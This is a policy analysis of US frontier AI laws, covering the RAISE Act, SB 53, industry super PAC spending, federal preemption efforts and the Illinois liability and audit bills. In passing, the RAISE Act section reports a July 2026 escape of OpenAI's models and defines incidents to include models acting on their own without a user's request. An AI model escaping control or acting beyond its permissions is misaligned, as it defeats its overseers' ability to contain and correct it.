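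This was a duty of conduct, closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53. Reason Foundation's *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI* objected that it gave the attorney general "extraordinary discretion" to decide which risks were unreasonable. Judges would have made the final decision, but the attorney general would have chosen whom to sue. Hochul similarly complained in her signing memorandum that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

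The table compares the final law with S6953-A, an earlier version of the bill published by the New York State Senate. That version already contained the ban.

| Provision | S6953-A | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers that have spent over $100 million on computing for frontier models | Frontier developers with over $500 million in revenue |
| Release of a dangerous model | Illegal if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
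| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million per violation |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Risks from internal use | No regular report | Summary to the state every three months |
| Oversight | Existing homeland security division receives documents | New office in the Department of Financial Services, with power to write rules |
| Start | 90 days after enactment | 1 January 2027 |

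Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* is the source for the final fine, though some summaries list $3 million for repeat violations. S6953-A would also have required yearly independent audits, which the final law does not require.

Suppose a developer's own tests show that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, and the developer releases it without safeguards. The ban would have let the attorney general sue at once for up to $10 million and ask a judge to intervene. Under the final law, the state has a case only if the developer broke its own framework, misled the public or failed to report something. The release itself would be legal if the framework allowed it.

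The rewrite also narrowed which incidents companies must report to the state. Under S6953-A, safety incidents included the theft of a model's weights and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if the event clearly showed a higher risk of critical harm, even when nobody was hurt. OpenAI would probably have had to report the July 2026 escape of its models under that definition. The final law adopted some of California's key definitions, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and California counts most incidents only after a death or injury.

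New York kept some provisions that California lacks. Companies must report incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and the new office can write detailed rules without waiting for the legislature. Those rules could make companies' reports more informative, but they probably couldn't restore a ban that legislators removed.

### Who wanted the changes

Andrews reported for IAPP, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul had leverage because she could veto the bill. She signed it on 19 December after legislators promised amendments, and the signed text still contained the old computing thresholds, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). She signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) found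 that most of them brought the law into line with California's.

Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill from the start, and one of its partners, Anjney Midha, publicly called it stupid. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said in June 2025 that the company had no official position but that the bill seemed too broad and might hurt smaller companies. After the December deal, Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the law and called for federal legislation.

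The two companies therefore gave their support after the ban was removed and the fines were reduced. This is consistent with a wish to forestall stricter rules, and also with Anthropic's long-standing objection to vague standards enforced before any harm occurs. Clark's worry about small companies is harder to reconcile with a plan to burden them. The new revenue threshold helped such companies considerably. A well-funded start-up that had spent $150 million on computing and sold almost nothing would have had the main duties under S6953-A, but is now exempt from the heaviest ones.

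### Leading the Future and the campaign against Bores

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, provided it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. Moore (2025), in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*, reported that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Sataua (2026), in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared*, reported that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave at least as much between them.

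The network describes its aims more mildly, saying it supports AI regulation but wants Congress to take the lead, according to *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026). In practice it wants light rules and a single national standard that overrides state laws. *Anthropic pledges $20 million to candidates who favor AI safety* (Birnbaum) put the network's planned spending for 2026 at $125 million.

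Leading the Future's main target was Bores, who was running in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First, a rival network that wants stronger AI safeguards, spent about $15 million supporting him. Other outside groups took the total above $40 million, making the race the most expensive House primary of the cycle.

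Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator. Bores's supporters in the AI industry outspent his opponents in the industry by nearly two to one, so Leading the Future does not deserve credit for the result. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so the RAISE Act's sponsor lost to someone with similar views on the AI industry.

The cost of the New York law doesn't explain spending of $8.1 million. The highest rough estimate of paperwork costs for a comparable federal rule was $228,000 a year, so that sum would cover 35 years. The spending also continued after Hochul had softened the law and OpenAI had welcomed it. Defeating one prominent sponsor is cheaper than fighting a bill in every state, and the donors were more likely trying to discourage other legislators from writing such laws, as Bores alleged. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) gives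 the same account of the network's purpose.

### Anthropic's donations and what they could pay for

Two former members of Congress started Public First in late 2025 to counter Leading the Future. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's advocacy arm, Public First Action, in February 2026. By the end of June the group had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, so its $40 million is at most about two-fifths of a total of more than $100 million.

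Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) lists the group's priorities. The group wants the public to see more of what AI companies do, opposes overriding state laws without a strong federal standard, and supports export controls on AI chips and rules for the gravest risks.

Accounts differ on what Anthropic's money paid for. Reuters' *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group backing AI regulation* (2026) described the February gift as money to back candidates. In July Anthropic (2026) wrote that neither donation could be used to influence any candidate's election, and that both were only for public education and policy work.

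Even if Public First Action follows that restriction exactly, the gift can still help candidates. Suppose a group has $60 million from other donors and plans to spend $30 million of it on education. If a new donor gives $30 million for education alone, the group can spend the full $60 million on elections. Anthropic can truthfully say it did not buy advertisements for Bores, but its gift may have made them easier to afford.

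Executives' own donations have no such restriction. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that favours AI regulation, according to *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). He and five employees gave more than $2.2 million to support congressional candidates who want more government control of AI, including compulsory testing and audits, according to *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (InternetUA, 2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. Those rules would go well beyond SB 53 and would apply to Anthropic.

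### Meta's own committees

Meta concentrated on state elections. In 2025 it set up one super PAC for California and another, the American Technology Excellence Project, for other states. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to spend $65 million. This focus is consistent with Meta expecting the next binding rules to come from the states.

In California, Meta and other technology interests spent tens of millions of dollars on races that could affect AI and data centre rules, according to *Google and Meta spent big this election cycle* (Johnson and Kimelman, 2026). They supplied at least a fifth of all contributions to outside groups active in legislative races. *Voters rebuked Elon Musk, but not California billionaires’ spending in down-ballot races* (Wolffe, 2026) found that at least nine Democrats backed by technology companies won seats in November. Some would have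 won anyway, but the industry will have more allies in the legislature that passed both SB 1047 and SB 53.

### The November results

The money did much less in Congress. AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, and most of it went to the primaries. Some of the main contests were:

| Race | AI super PAC spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Bores; about $15 million for him | Bores lost |
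| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham, from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data-centre PAC | Graham lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint, from Leading the Future | Flint conceded |
| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz, from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer, from Public First | Moskowitz won |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts, from Public First | Ricketts won |

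Democrats won control of Congress, and most Republicans that either network backed in close races lost. Graham's opponent called her "Data Center Darline", so the industry's support may have hurt her. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures the same day.

Leading the Future had already become cautious. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes AI super PACs changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's analysis. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank.

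Spending in safe seats is weak evidence of which policies a donor wants, because the candidate would win without it. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how the cryptocurrency industry spends on such races to reward loyal politicians and inflate its record of wins. An AI donor who does the same is buying goodwill for later. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

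### What the money shows about preferences

Brockman's $25 million suggests that he opposed state AI laws far more strongly than OpenAI's statements implied. Endorsing a bill costs a company nothing, but $25 million is a real expense even for a billionaire, and donations also show whom the donor wants to stop. OpenAI had welcomed the RAISE Act, and it publicly supported Illinois's audit bill in the same year that its president's money helped fund a campaign against the RAISE Act's author.

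Anyone predicting how OpenAI will behave when a strict bill comes close to passing should give some weight to its president's donations, although there are innocent explanations for them. Brockman may disagree with OpenAI's policy staff, or he may accept audits but think that only Congress should require them. He also gave to a network with many aims and may not have chosen its targets.

Anthropic's executives also differ in their political giving. Shultz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Co-Founder Tom Brown Made More Donations to Conservative Causes* that Brown, another co-founder, gave $250,000 to the Senate Leadership Fund, a Republican super PAC. Shultz connects the donation to the company's efforts to win favour with the Trump administration. The fund supports Republican Senate candidates in general, so the donation is poor evidence about AI policy, but it is a reminder that a company seeking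 influence may pay people who don't share its stated views.

Disclosure records also leave gaps. Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which one watchdog group alleges broke federal disclosure rules. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in donations from AI developers and a few individuals, over twice what AI super PACs spent on congressional races. Some of the difference was unspent or went to advocacy that is harder to trace.

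### Anthropic's spending as an attempt at capture

Accelerationist critics, who think these laws are needless or hold back progress, see Anthropic's donations as more of the regulatory capture David Sacks had alleged. On this view, Anthropic is helping to elect its future regulators in the hope that they will adopt rules it already follows and its competitors do not. The price is low, since $40 million is about 0.004% of Anthropic's value, which Campaign Legal Center puts at close to $1 trillion.

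Chip export controls are these critics' best example. The controls would make it harder for Chinese developers to train competing models, including the free ones that hold down prices, and would do little harm to Anthropic. There are also security arguments for the controls, but a company that wanted to weaken foreign competitors would also ask for them.

The accusation is less convincing for the safety laws. Like SB 53, the RAISE Act spares start-ups the heaviest duties. Audits and compulsory tests would also cost Anthropic money and give outsiders more chances to find its mistakes. Anthropic might still gain if OpenAI or xAI had to do more to comply, but nobody has shown that the difference is large.

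The critics' side has the same conflict of interest, because Leading the Future's donors own large stakes in AI companies and want fewer state rules for them. Campaign Legal Center treats both networks as one effort by a small group of companies and investors to shape the rules for their own industry. Lasher seems to have agreed. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that he rejected both Anthropic and OpenAI in his victory speech and promised to regulate them anyway.

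## The attempts to block state AI laws from Washington

In the year before the election campaigns of 2026, opponents of state AI laws tried a quicker route, asking Washington to block such laws in all fifty states at once. They sought a ten-year ban on state AI laws in Congress, then an addition to a defence bill, an executive order and finally a White House outline for legislation. By March 2026 none of these had overturned a state transparency law. But the attempts led the companies to explain what they wanted in place of state rules, which ranged from a compulsory national standard to almost nothing.

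### What the companies asked for in March 2025

Early in 2025 the Trump administration invited comments on its AI Action Plan. In OpenAI's response, Lehane (2025) complained that state legislators had already introduced 781 AI-related bills that year. He proposed that developers work with the Commerce Department on a "purely voluntary and optional basis", keeping officials informed about risks and giving them facilities to test models. In return, participating companies would get liability protections, including exemption from state rules on frontier model security. His example of such a rule was SB 1047, which Newsom had vetoed nearly six months earlier, so OpenAI was presumably worried about a successor.

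Most of the leading developers had already agreed to similar voluntary testing under President Biden (Fortune, 2025), so OpenAI was offering to continue what it already did in exchange for relief from state law. It made a similar offer to California that August, asking the state to accept a federal agreement as compliance with its own law.

Google wanted Washington to "preempt a chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". It suggested a national framework for frontier models focused on national security. It also argued that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users", according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. Meta warned that fragmented state rules would raise costs and stifle innovation, as PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* reported, though it devoted most of its submission to defending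 open models. When Meta launched its national super PAC that September, one of its vice-presidents complained of a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations", according to Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation* (2025).

The trade group TechNet asked for a moratorium on state laws about developing frontier models "until national standards are adopted", according to Axios' *How tech is weighing in on Trump 2.0's AI stance* (2025). Congress soon considered a much broader ban that did not depend on any national standard.

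### The ten-year moratorium

In May 2025 the House passed President Trump's tax and spending bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The clause covered laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 Organizations, 10 Different Reasons to Oppose the 10-Year AI Moratorium*. That wording would almost certainly have covered SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which require AI developers to publish safety frameworks.

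R Street Institute's *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium* explains that the ban was aimed at AI-specific rules, so ordinary negligence law would probably have survived. The ban would have stopped states from requiring developers to disclose their safety practices. Injured people could then still have sued, but without the evidence that disclosure might have given them.

Incompas, a trade group whose members include Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, lobbied for the ban. Its chief executive, Chip Pickering, called it "the right policy at the right time for American leadership", according to AppleInsider's *Meta, Amazon, and more want 10 year ban on states regulating AI*. None of the four companies would comment to the *Financial Times*, which first reported the story, so it is unclear how strongly each of them supported the ban.

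Anthropic publicly opposed the ban. In a *New York Times* op-ed that June, Amodei called it "far too blunt an instrument" for a technology that might change the world within two years. He sympathised with the wish to avoid inconsistent state laws, but wrote that without a federal plan the country would have "no ability for states to act, and no national policy as a backstop".

Amodei wanted Congress and the White House to write a national transparency standard instead. Developers would have to adopt and publish policies for testing their models, and disclose how they planned to reduce the risks they found. Congress could use what it learned to decide whether to go further. In the meantime, states could pass narrow transparency laws, which the national standard could later supersede, according to The Hill's *Anthropic CEO*.

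The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium, adopting an amendment from Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. *Senators Reject 10-Year Ban on State-Level AI Regulation* (Perrigo and Chow, 2025) called the vote a significant defeat for the technology industry. Much of the opposition to the moratorium came from defenders of states' rights and from groups worried about sexual deepfakes, child safety, housing discrimination and fraud, so the vote was not an endorsement of frontier safety laws. Eight days after the vote, Senator Wiener turned SB 53 into a transparency bill.

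Anthropic's opposition to the moratorium is good evidence that it was not merely trying to forestall stricter rules. The moratorium would have stopped states from enforcing a law like SB 1047 until 2035, so a company with only that aim could have kept quiet and would not have needed to support a milder law. Anthropic may have sincerely believed in disclosure, but it may also have wanted to look responsible or to see competitors regulated.

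### A weak federal rule as a ceiling or a floor

A federal transparency law could have relieved developers of stricter state rules or merely added to them, depending on whether Congress made it a ceiling or a floor. Take the earlier example of a company that sees a 30% chance of a strict law costing $100 million and could comply with a mild one for $5 million. If the strict law would come from a state, its expected costs in millions of dollars are:

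| Federal law | Cost of federal rule | Expected cost of state rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Weak rule as a ceiling | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Weak rule as a floor | 5 | 30 | 35 |
| Strict rule as a ceiling | 100 | 0 | 100 |

The weak ceiling saves the company $25 million, while the weak floor costs it $5 million and still lets states pass strict laws. A company that wants to prevent strict rules should therefore lobby for the ceiling and oppose the floor, unless the floor would convince state legislators that the problem is under control. In this example, the floor would save the company money if it cut the chance of a strict state law from 30% to below 25%.

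A company can also want a federal limit on state laws to avoid complying with fifty different ones, so the strength of the federal rule it would accept in return is better evidence of its motive. OpenAI's March 2025 offer, which imposed no compulsory duties, fits very well with the explanation that companies were trying to forestall stricter rules.

Andreessen Horowitz, also known as a16z, offered slightly more. In a16z's *A Roadmap for Federal AI Legislation*, the firm proposed that developers of powerful base models disclose a short list of "AI model facts":

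- who built the model;
- its release date and the period its training data covers;
- its intended uses and its types of input and output;
- the languages it supports;
- its terms of service or licence.

This is close to the short report that SB 53 requires from smaller frontier developers. It includes no safety framework, test results, incident reports or whistleblower protections. The firm wanted Congress to lead in regulating model development, leaving states to police harmful uses and courts to hear injury claims. If Congress had enacted that division of powers, federal law would have required OpenAI and Google to disclose less about safety than California already did.

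The firm did suggest that a federal office test models for dangerous capabilities, but it did not propose requiring developers to act on the results. It justified the short list by the needs of start-ups, which it calls "Little Tech". a16z's *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* argued that a patchwork of state laws might burden large companies but could "cripple" small ones. That argument supports exempting start-ups, as SB 53 largely does, but it does not justify sparing the largest developers from publishing their safety tests.

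Amodei's proposal also drew objections from Brennan, Kak and Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (2025), they warned that a federal law that required basic disclosures and barred stricter state rules could be as harmful as no regulation. They compared his op-ed to technology companies' response to calls for bans on police use of facial recognition in 2019. Several companies began to say they favoured regulation, and Washington state passed a law, with Microsoft's support, that provided for optional audits instead of a ban.

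Their warning applies to Anthropic's July 2025 framework, which included neither incident reporting nor outside audits. If Congress had enacted it as a ceiling over all state laws on frontier safety, California could not have required incident reports and Illinois could not have required outside audits. A ceiling over only state laws on publishing safety policies would have done much less damage. In June 2025 Amodei was vague about which state laws would be preempted, and a year later Anthropic set stronger conditions for preemption.

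### The accusation against Jack Clark and Anthropic

By August 2025 OpenAI, Meta and Google were again pressing Congress and the White House to block state rules, according to Bloomberg's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025). Newsom signed SB 53 at the end of September. Two weeks later, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, Jack Clark, shared an essay called "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". He wrote that he was "deeply afraid" of where AI was heading (Lee, 2025, *Anthropic's AI Principles Make It a White House Target*). He also compared AI to "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and argued that developers should be open about what they were building and listen to people's concerns, according to 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke*.

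David Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) also quotes his claim that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy that is damaging the startup ecosystem".

Sacks repeated the full accusation in August 2026. He said Anthropic frightens people about AI so that governments will adopt strict rules, which Anthropic can easily comply with but start-ups and open-source projects can't, leaving it with less competition. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) describes this version. Anthropic's essays and warnings are central to the accusation because, on this view, fear persuades legislators to act.

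Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later the company published a longer reply, *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership* (Amodei, 2025). Amodei repeated that Anthropic would prefer a national standard, and pointed out that it had proposed an early version of SB 53's exemption for companies with less than $500 million in revenue. He added that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among Anthropic's most important customers.

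A draft White House executive order dated 19 November, published in full by Transformer, blamed "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy" for inciting laws like those of California and Colorado. It also dismissed SB 53 as resting on a "purely speculative suspicion" that AI might pose catastrophic risk. The order that Trump signed contains neither passage.

Sacks's claim that Anthropic was to blame for the "frenzy" is hard to defend. OpenAI had counted 781 state bills almost six months before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Joel Kaplan, Meta's policy chief, put the 2025 total at about 1,100 in a sponsored Axios interview, *Inside the AI race*. Many of the state laws in dispute had little to do with Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe. For example, the Colorado law that Trump criticised in his final order concerns discrimination by algorithms.

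### Whether the exemption for small firms answers the charge

SB 53 was poorly suited to burdening small rivals because it mainly bound a few large companies, including Anthropic, which was then earning at an annual rate of $7 billion. Amodei overstated the point when he wrote that the law exempts every company below the revenue threshold, because smaller frontier developers still have a few light duties.

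Amodei had told KQED in September that Anthropic did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused" of it. The company therefore had a reputational reason as well as a principled one to support the exemption. Its support is weaker evidence of good intentions as a result, but the exemption is just as useful to start-ups.

The best reply to this test is that California's legislature could lower the threshold. Two months before SB 53 passed, Anthropic had proposed a revenue cut-off of around $100 million. A company can also grow past the threshold quickly. Anthropic's revenue rate rose sevenfold in nine months, and at that speed a company with $100 million in revenue would cross the $500 million line in under eight months. By then it could easily afford the paperwork, though it might not yet have staff who knew how to do it.

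Start-ups can also be affected as customers, since they might pay more or wait longer for models from the companies the law covers. The price increase should be tiny. Suppose a developer with revenue of $500 million spends $228,000 a year on compliance, the highest of the earlier estimates, and passes all of it on to customers. A start-up that buys $1 million of its services would pay about $460 more. Delays would matter more, especially under a law that required approval or lengthy tests. Amodei's argument about customers is incomplete, because the start-ups that build on Claude are not the ones that train competing models.

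Sacks's case is strongest on open models. A start-up may rely on a free model made by a large company, and if regulation discouraged that company from releasing it, the start-up would suffer even though it was exempt. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so it would gain from the loss of a free alternative. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic was the most prominent company not to sign an industry letter urging Washington not to restrict open models. Amodei said he had "never advocated" a ban.

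This objection is weak against SB 53, the law Sacks was attacking in 2025, because SB 53 does not restrict open releases or make developers liable for what others do with altered copies. It would be much stronger against licensing or a rule that let the government block a release, so the charge needs testing again for each stricter law that Anthropic supports.

Sacks's side could also be accused of attempted regulatory capture. Sacks was a venture capitalist, and Transformer noted that the draft order's plan to challenge state laws closely resembled the interstate commerce argument in a16z's *The Commerce Clause in the Age of AI*, published that September. The resemblance doesn't prove that a16z shaped the draft, but if Anthropic's public campaigning is evidence of attempted capture, so is the draft's similarity to a donor's legal theory.

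### The defence bill and the executive order of December 2025

In mid-November 2025, House Republican leaders considered adding preemption of state AI laws to the National Defense Authorization Act, the yearly defence bill that Congress treats as essential. Trump endorsed blocking state laws the next day (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). A broad moratorium would have stopped California and New York from enforcing their transparency laws. A narrower provision might have spared those laws or replaced them with a federal standard. Republican governors, including Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, objected, and the attempt failed.

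Trump then acted without Congress. In his order of 11 December, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he called for a "minimally burdensome" national standard and told federal agencies to act against state laws in the meantime:

- the attorney general would set up a task force within 30 days to challenge state AI laws in court;
- the Commerce Department would list "onerous" state laws within 90 days;
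- states on that list would lose some federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed;
- the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would consider a national disclosure standard that overrode conflicting state laws.

Transparency laws were an obvious target because the Commerce Department had to identify laws that might force developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects against compelled speech as well as censorship. A challenge to SB 53's requirement to publish a model's release date would be weak, since the date is a plain fact, but a challenge to its requirement to describe catastrophic risks would be stronger, because a company could argue that the state was forcing it to express a contested opinion.

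An FCC standard could have been the weak ceiling that Brennan and colleagues feared. If it had required only a few basic facts and the agency had treated additional state requirements as conflicting, it would have overridden most of SB 53's disclosure requirements for large developers. But it is doubtful that the FCC could override state law in this way. TechFreedom's *On AI Regulation, FCC, FTC Must Stay Within Statutory Authority* argues that Congress has given the agency no power to preempt state AI laws. OpenAI had also acknowledged in its March submission that preemption would need an act of Congress.

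The order itself therefore did not void any state law. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January. The threat to funding could still discourage other states from legislating, particularly poorer ones with few large AI companies to regulate.

The order also gave Sacks, as Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a part in choosing which state laws to target. He would advise the task force and the Commerce Department and help draft a proposal for Congress. That proposal had to leave states free to protect children, regulate data centre infrastructure and set rules for their own use of AI. Trump did not list catastrophic risk or transparency among the protected subjects.

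### The White House framework of March 2026

The proposal appeared on 20 March 2026 as a four-page outline. It asked Congress to override state AI laws that imposed "undue burdens" and not to create a new federal body to regulate AI. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumer protection and child safety, but could not regulate the development of AI. Latham & Watkins' *Trump Administration Takes Major Steps Toward Comprehensive Federal AI Regulation* (2026) calls it a non-binding "wish list" and advises companies to assume that state laws still apply.

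If Congress had enacted the outline as written, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would probably have lost most of their force, because they regulate how companies develop and test frontier models. Nothing would have replaced them. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress*, which supports the outline, notes that it includes no transparency or testing duties for frontier developers and no protection for whistleblowers, and urges Congress to add national disclosure rules. The outline offered less than the five facts from Andreessen Horowitz.

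States could still have enforced their general consumer laws, which California later used to sue OpenAI over misleading statements about its testing. But developers would no longer have had to make statements about their testing, so a cautious company could have reduced its legal risk by publishing less.

The outline also resembled what Google had requested a year earlier. It would have barred states from penalising developers for a third party's unlawful use of their models. In the earlier example of a cyberattack on a power company, California could not have fined the developer, however careless it had been. The power company might still have been able to sue for its losses, depending on what Congress meant by a penalty. Anthropic had asked for the opposite in its 2024 proposal for SB 1047.

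Republicans did not agree on this either. Days before the White House published its outline, Senator Blackburn released a 291-page draft bill that would have let federal and state attorneys general, and injured people, sue AI developers that failed to take reasonable care. Engine, a group that represents start-ups and favours preemption, reports in *Digesting Trump’s AI wishlist for Congress* that the failed attempts to pass preemption through the spending and defence bills had turned even some previously open-minded legislators against it. To win them over, supporters would have to offer federal safety rules in return, as the House draft of June 2026 did with its audits.

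## The Illinois bills on liability protection and audits

In the spring of 2026, Illinois legislators considered whether a developer that publishes its safety practices should get protection from lawsuits in return. SB 3444 would have given developers that protection for the largest disasters. SB 315 left liability as it was and required large developers to hire outside auditors. OpenAI supported both bills, while Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and supported SB 315.

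### The shield in SB 3444

Senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), in the Illinois General Assembly on 4 February. Under the bill, a developer would not have been liable for a "critical harm" unless it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. To qualify, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it until the model's release, and publish a transparency report at release.

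The definition of critical harm closely matched the one in New York's June 2025 bill, with the same thresholds of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

Recklessness roughly means consciously ignoring a serious risk, whereas most lawsuits over accidents allege only carelessness. The shield was stronger than a rule that treats compliance as reasonable care, because victims could have proved that the developer was careless and still lost.

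Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest battleground*, reported that the bill required a public safety plan but had no means of enforcing it. That is nearly right. A developer that published nothing would have paid no fine, but it would have lost the shield. The duty to follow the protocol was a real condition too, though the bill left several ways around it:

- The duty ended at release. A developer could promise to monitor its model for misuse, stop a month after launch and keep the shield.
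- A developer with a similar protocol would automatically have met the conditions if it agreed to follow the EU's code or signed a testing agreement with a federal agency. Complying with another state's similar law would also have been enough.
- A new model needed no new protocol or report if the developer did not reasonably foresee a material difference from one it had already evaluated.

OpenAI had already committed to both the European code and federal testing, so under the bill's wording it could probably have claimed immunity from lawsuits even after breaking its own protocol. It had earlier asked California to accept the same arrangements as compliance. *The Safe Harbor Trap* (nomadsvagabonds, 2025) called that request "regulatory arbitrage".

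### Support, opposition and the bill's fate

OpenAI said it supported SB 3444's approach because that approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Anthropic came out against the bill in April. Cesar Fernandez, who runs its state government relations, told Munis that a good transparency law should not provide "a get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability".

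Anthropic backed SB 3261 instead, which combined safety plans and incident reports with rules to protect children. According to Munis, the bill would have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. In the bill's findings, the Illinois General Assembly would have declared that developers' voluntary reporting was too inconsistent to protect the public.

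Anthropic opposed a liability shield that would have covered it too. This is strong evidence that it did not support transparency laws mainly to protect itself from lawsuits. It is weaker evidence against a reputational motive, because experts told Munis that SB 3444 was unlikely to pass. Anthropic therefore gave up little by opposing the bill, and doing so made it look better than its main competitor.

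OpenAI's support for liability protection in Illinois counts against the explanation that companies were responding to immature science, because immature science is no reason to excuse carelessness. OpenAI had also asked the federal government for liability protections in March 2025. It may still have thought disclosure useful, but it wanted developers to get legal protection in return.

The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on 22 May, which usually means a bill has stalled (Illinois General Assembly, *SB3444*). Five days later, Cunningham, who had proposed SB 3444, signed on as a sponsor of SB 315, as did Senator Rachel Ventura. Ventura had taken the opposite approach in her own bill, SB 3502, which set out terms for suing AI developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Design Requirements Act*, 2026).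 SB 315 could attract both senators because it did not change who could sue.

### Whether liability suits an immature science

The companies argue against broad liability on the grounds that a developer cannot foresee everything millions of users will do with a model. They say a developer that must pay for all their misuse may not release the model at all. Google made part of this argument in 2025, when it said developers should not be responsible for misuse by customers.

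The worry that liability would deter releases is reasonable. Suppose a model would earn its developer $200 million, bring its users $800 million in benefits, and cause an expected $300 million of harm through misuse. Releasing the model would leave society $700 million better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $100 million, so it wouldn't release the model. The problem is worst for open models, because a company that gives its model away captures little of the benefit.

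A related argument is that nobody can price the risk, because insurers set premiums largely from past claims and there is no record of AI catastrophes to work from. But SB 3444 would have shifted this risk to victims, who know less about the model than its developer does. The United States addressed a similar problem in nuclear power with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what operators can owe but requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared pool for victims. Operators also need a licence. SB 3444 offered complete protection from negligence claims without requiring insurance or a fund.

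The economist Steven Shavell argued in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) that liability has an advantage over regulation when companies understand their risks better than officials do. Regulation has the advantage when companies could not pay for the harm they cause or would probably escape a lawsuit, and both conditions apply to frontier AI.

The companies' case for transparency supports the first half of Shavell's argument. Amodei has explained that Anthropic mostly pushed for disclosure because the risks were not yet clear enough for precise rules, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. That uncertainty is a reason for legislators not to prescribe particular safeguards, but liability doesn't require them to. Suppose a $30 million safeguard would cut the chance of a $5 billion disaster by one percentage point. A developer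 that would have to pay for the disaster saves an expected $50 million, so it buys the safeguard even if no official knows about it. Under SB 3444, a developer that qualified for the shield would have saved nothing by buying it.

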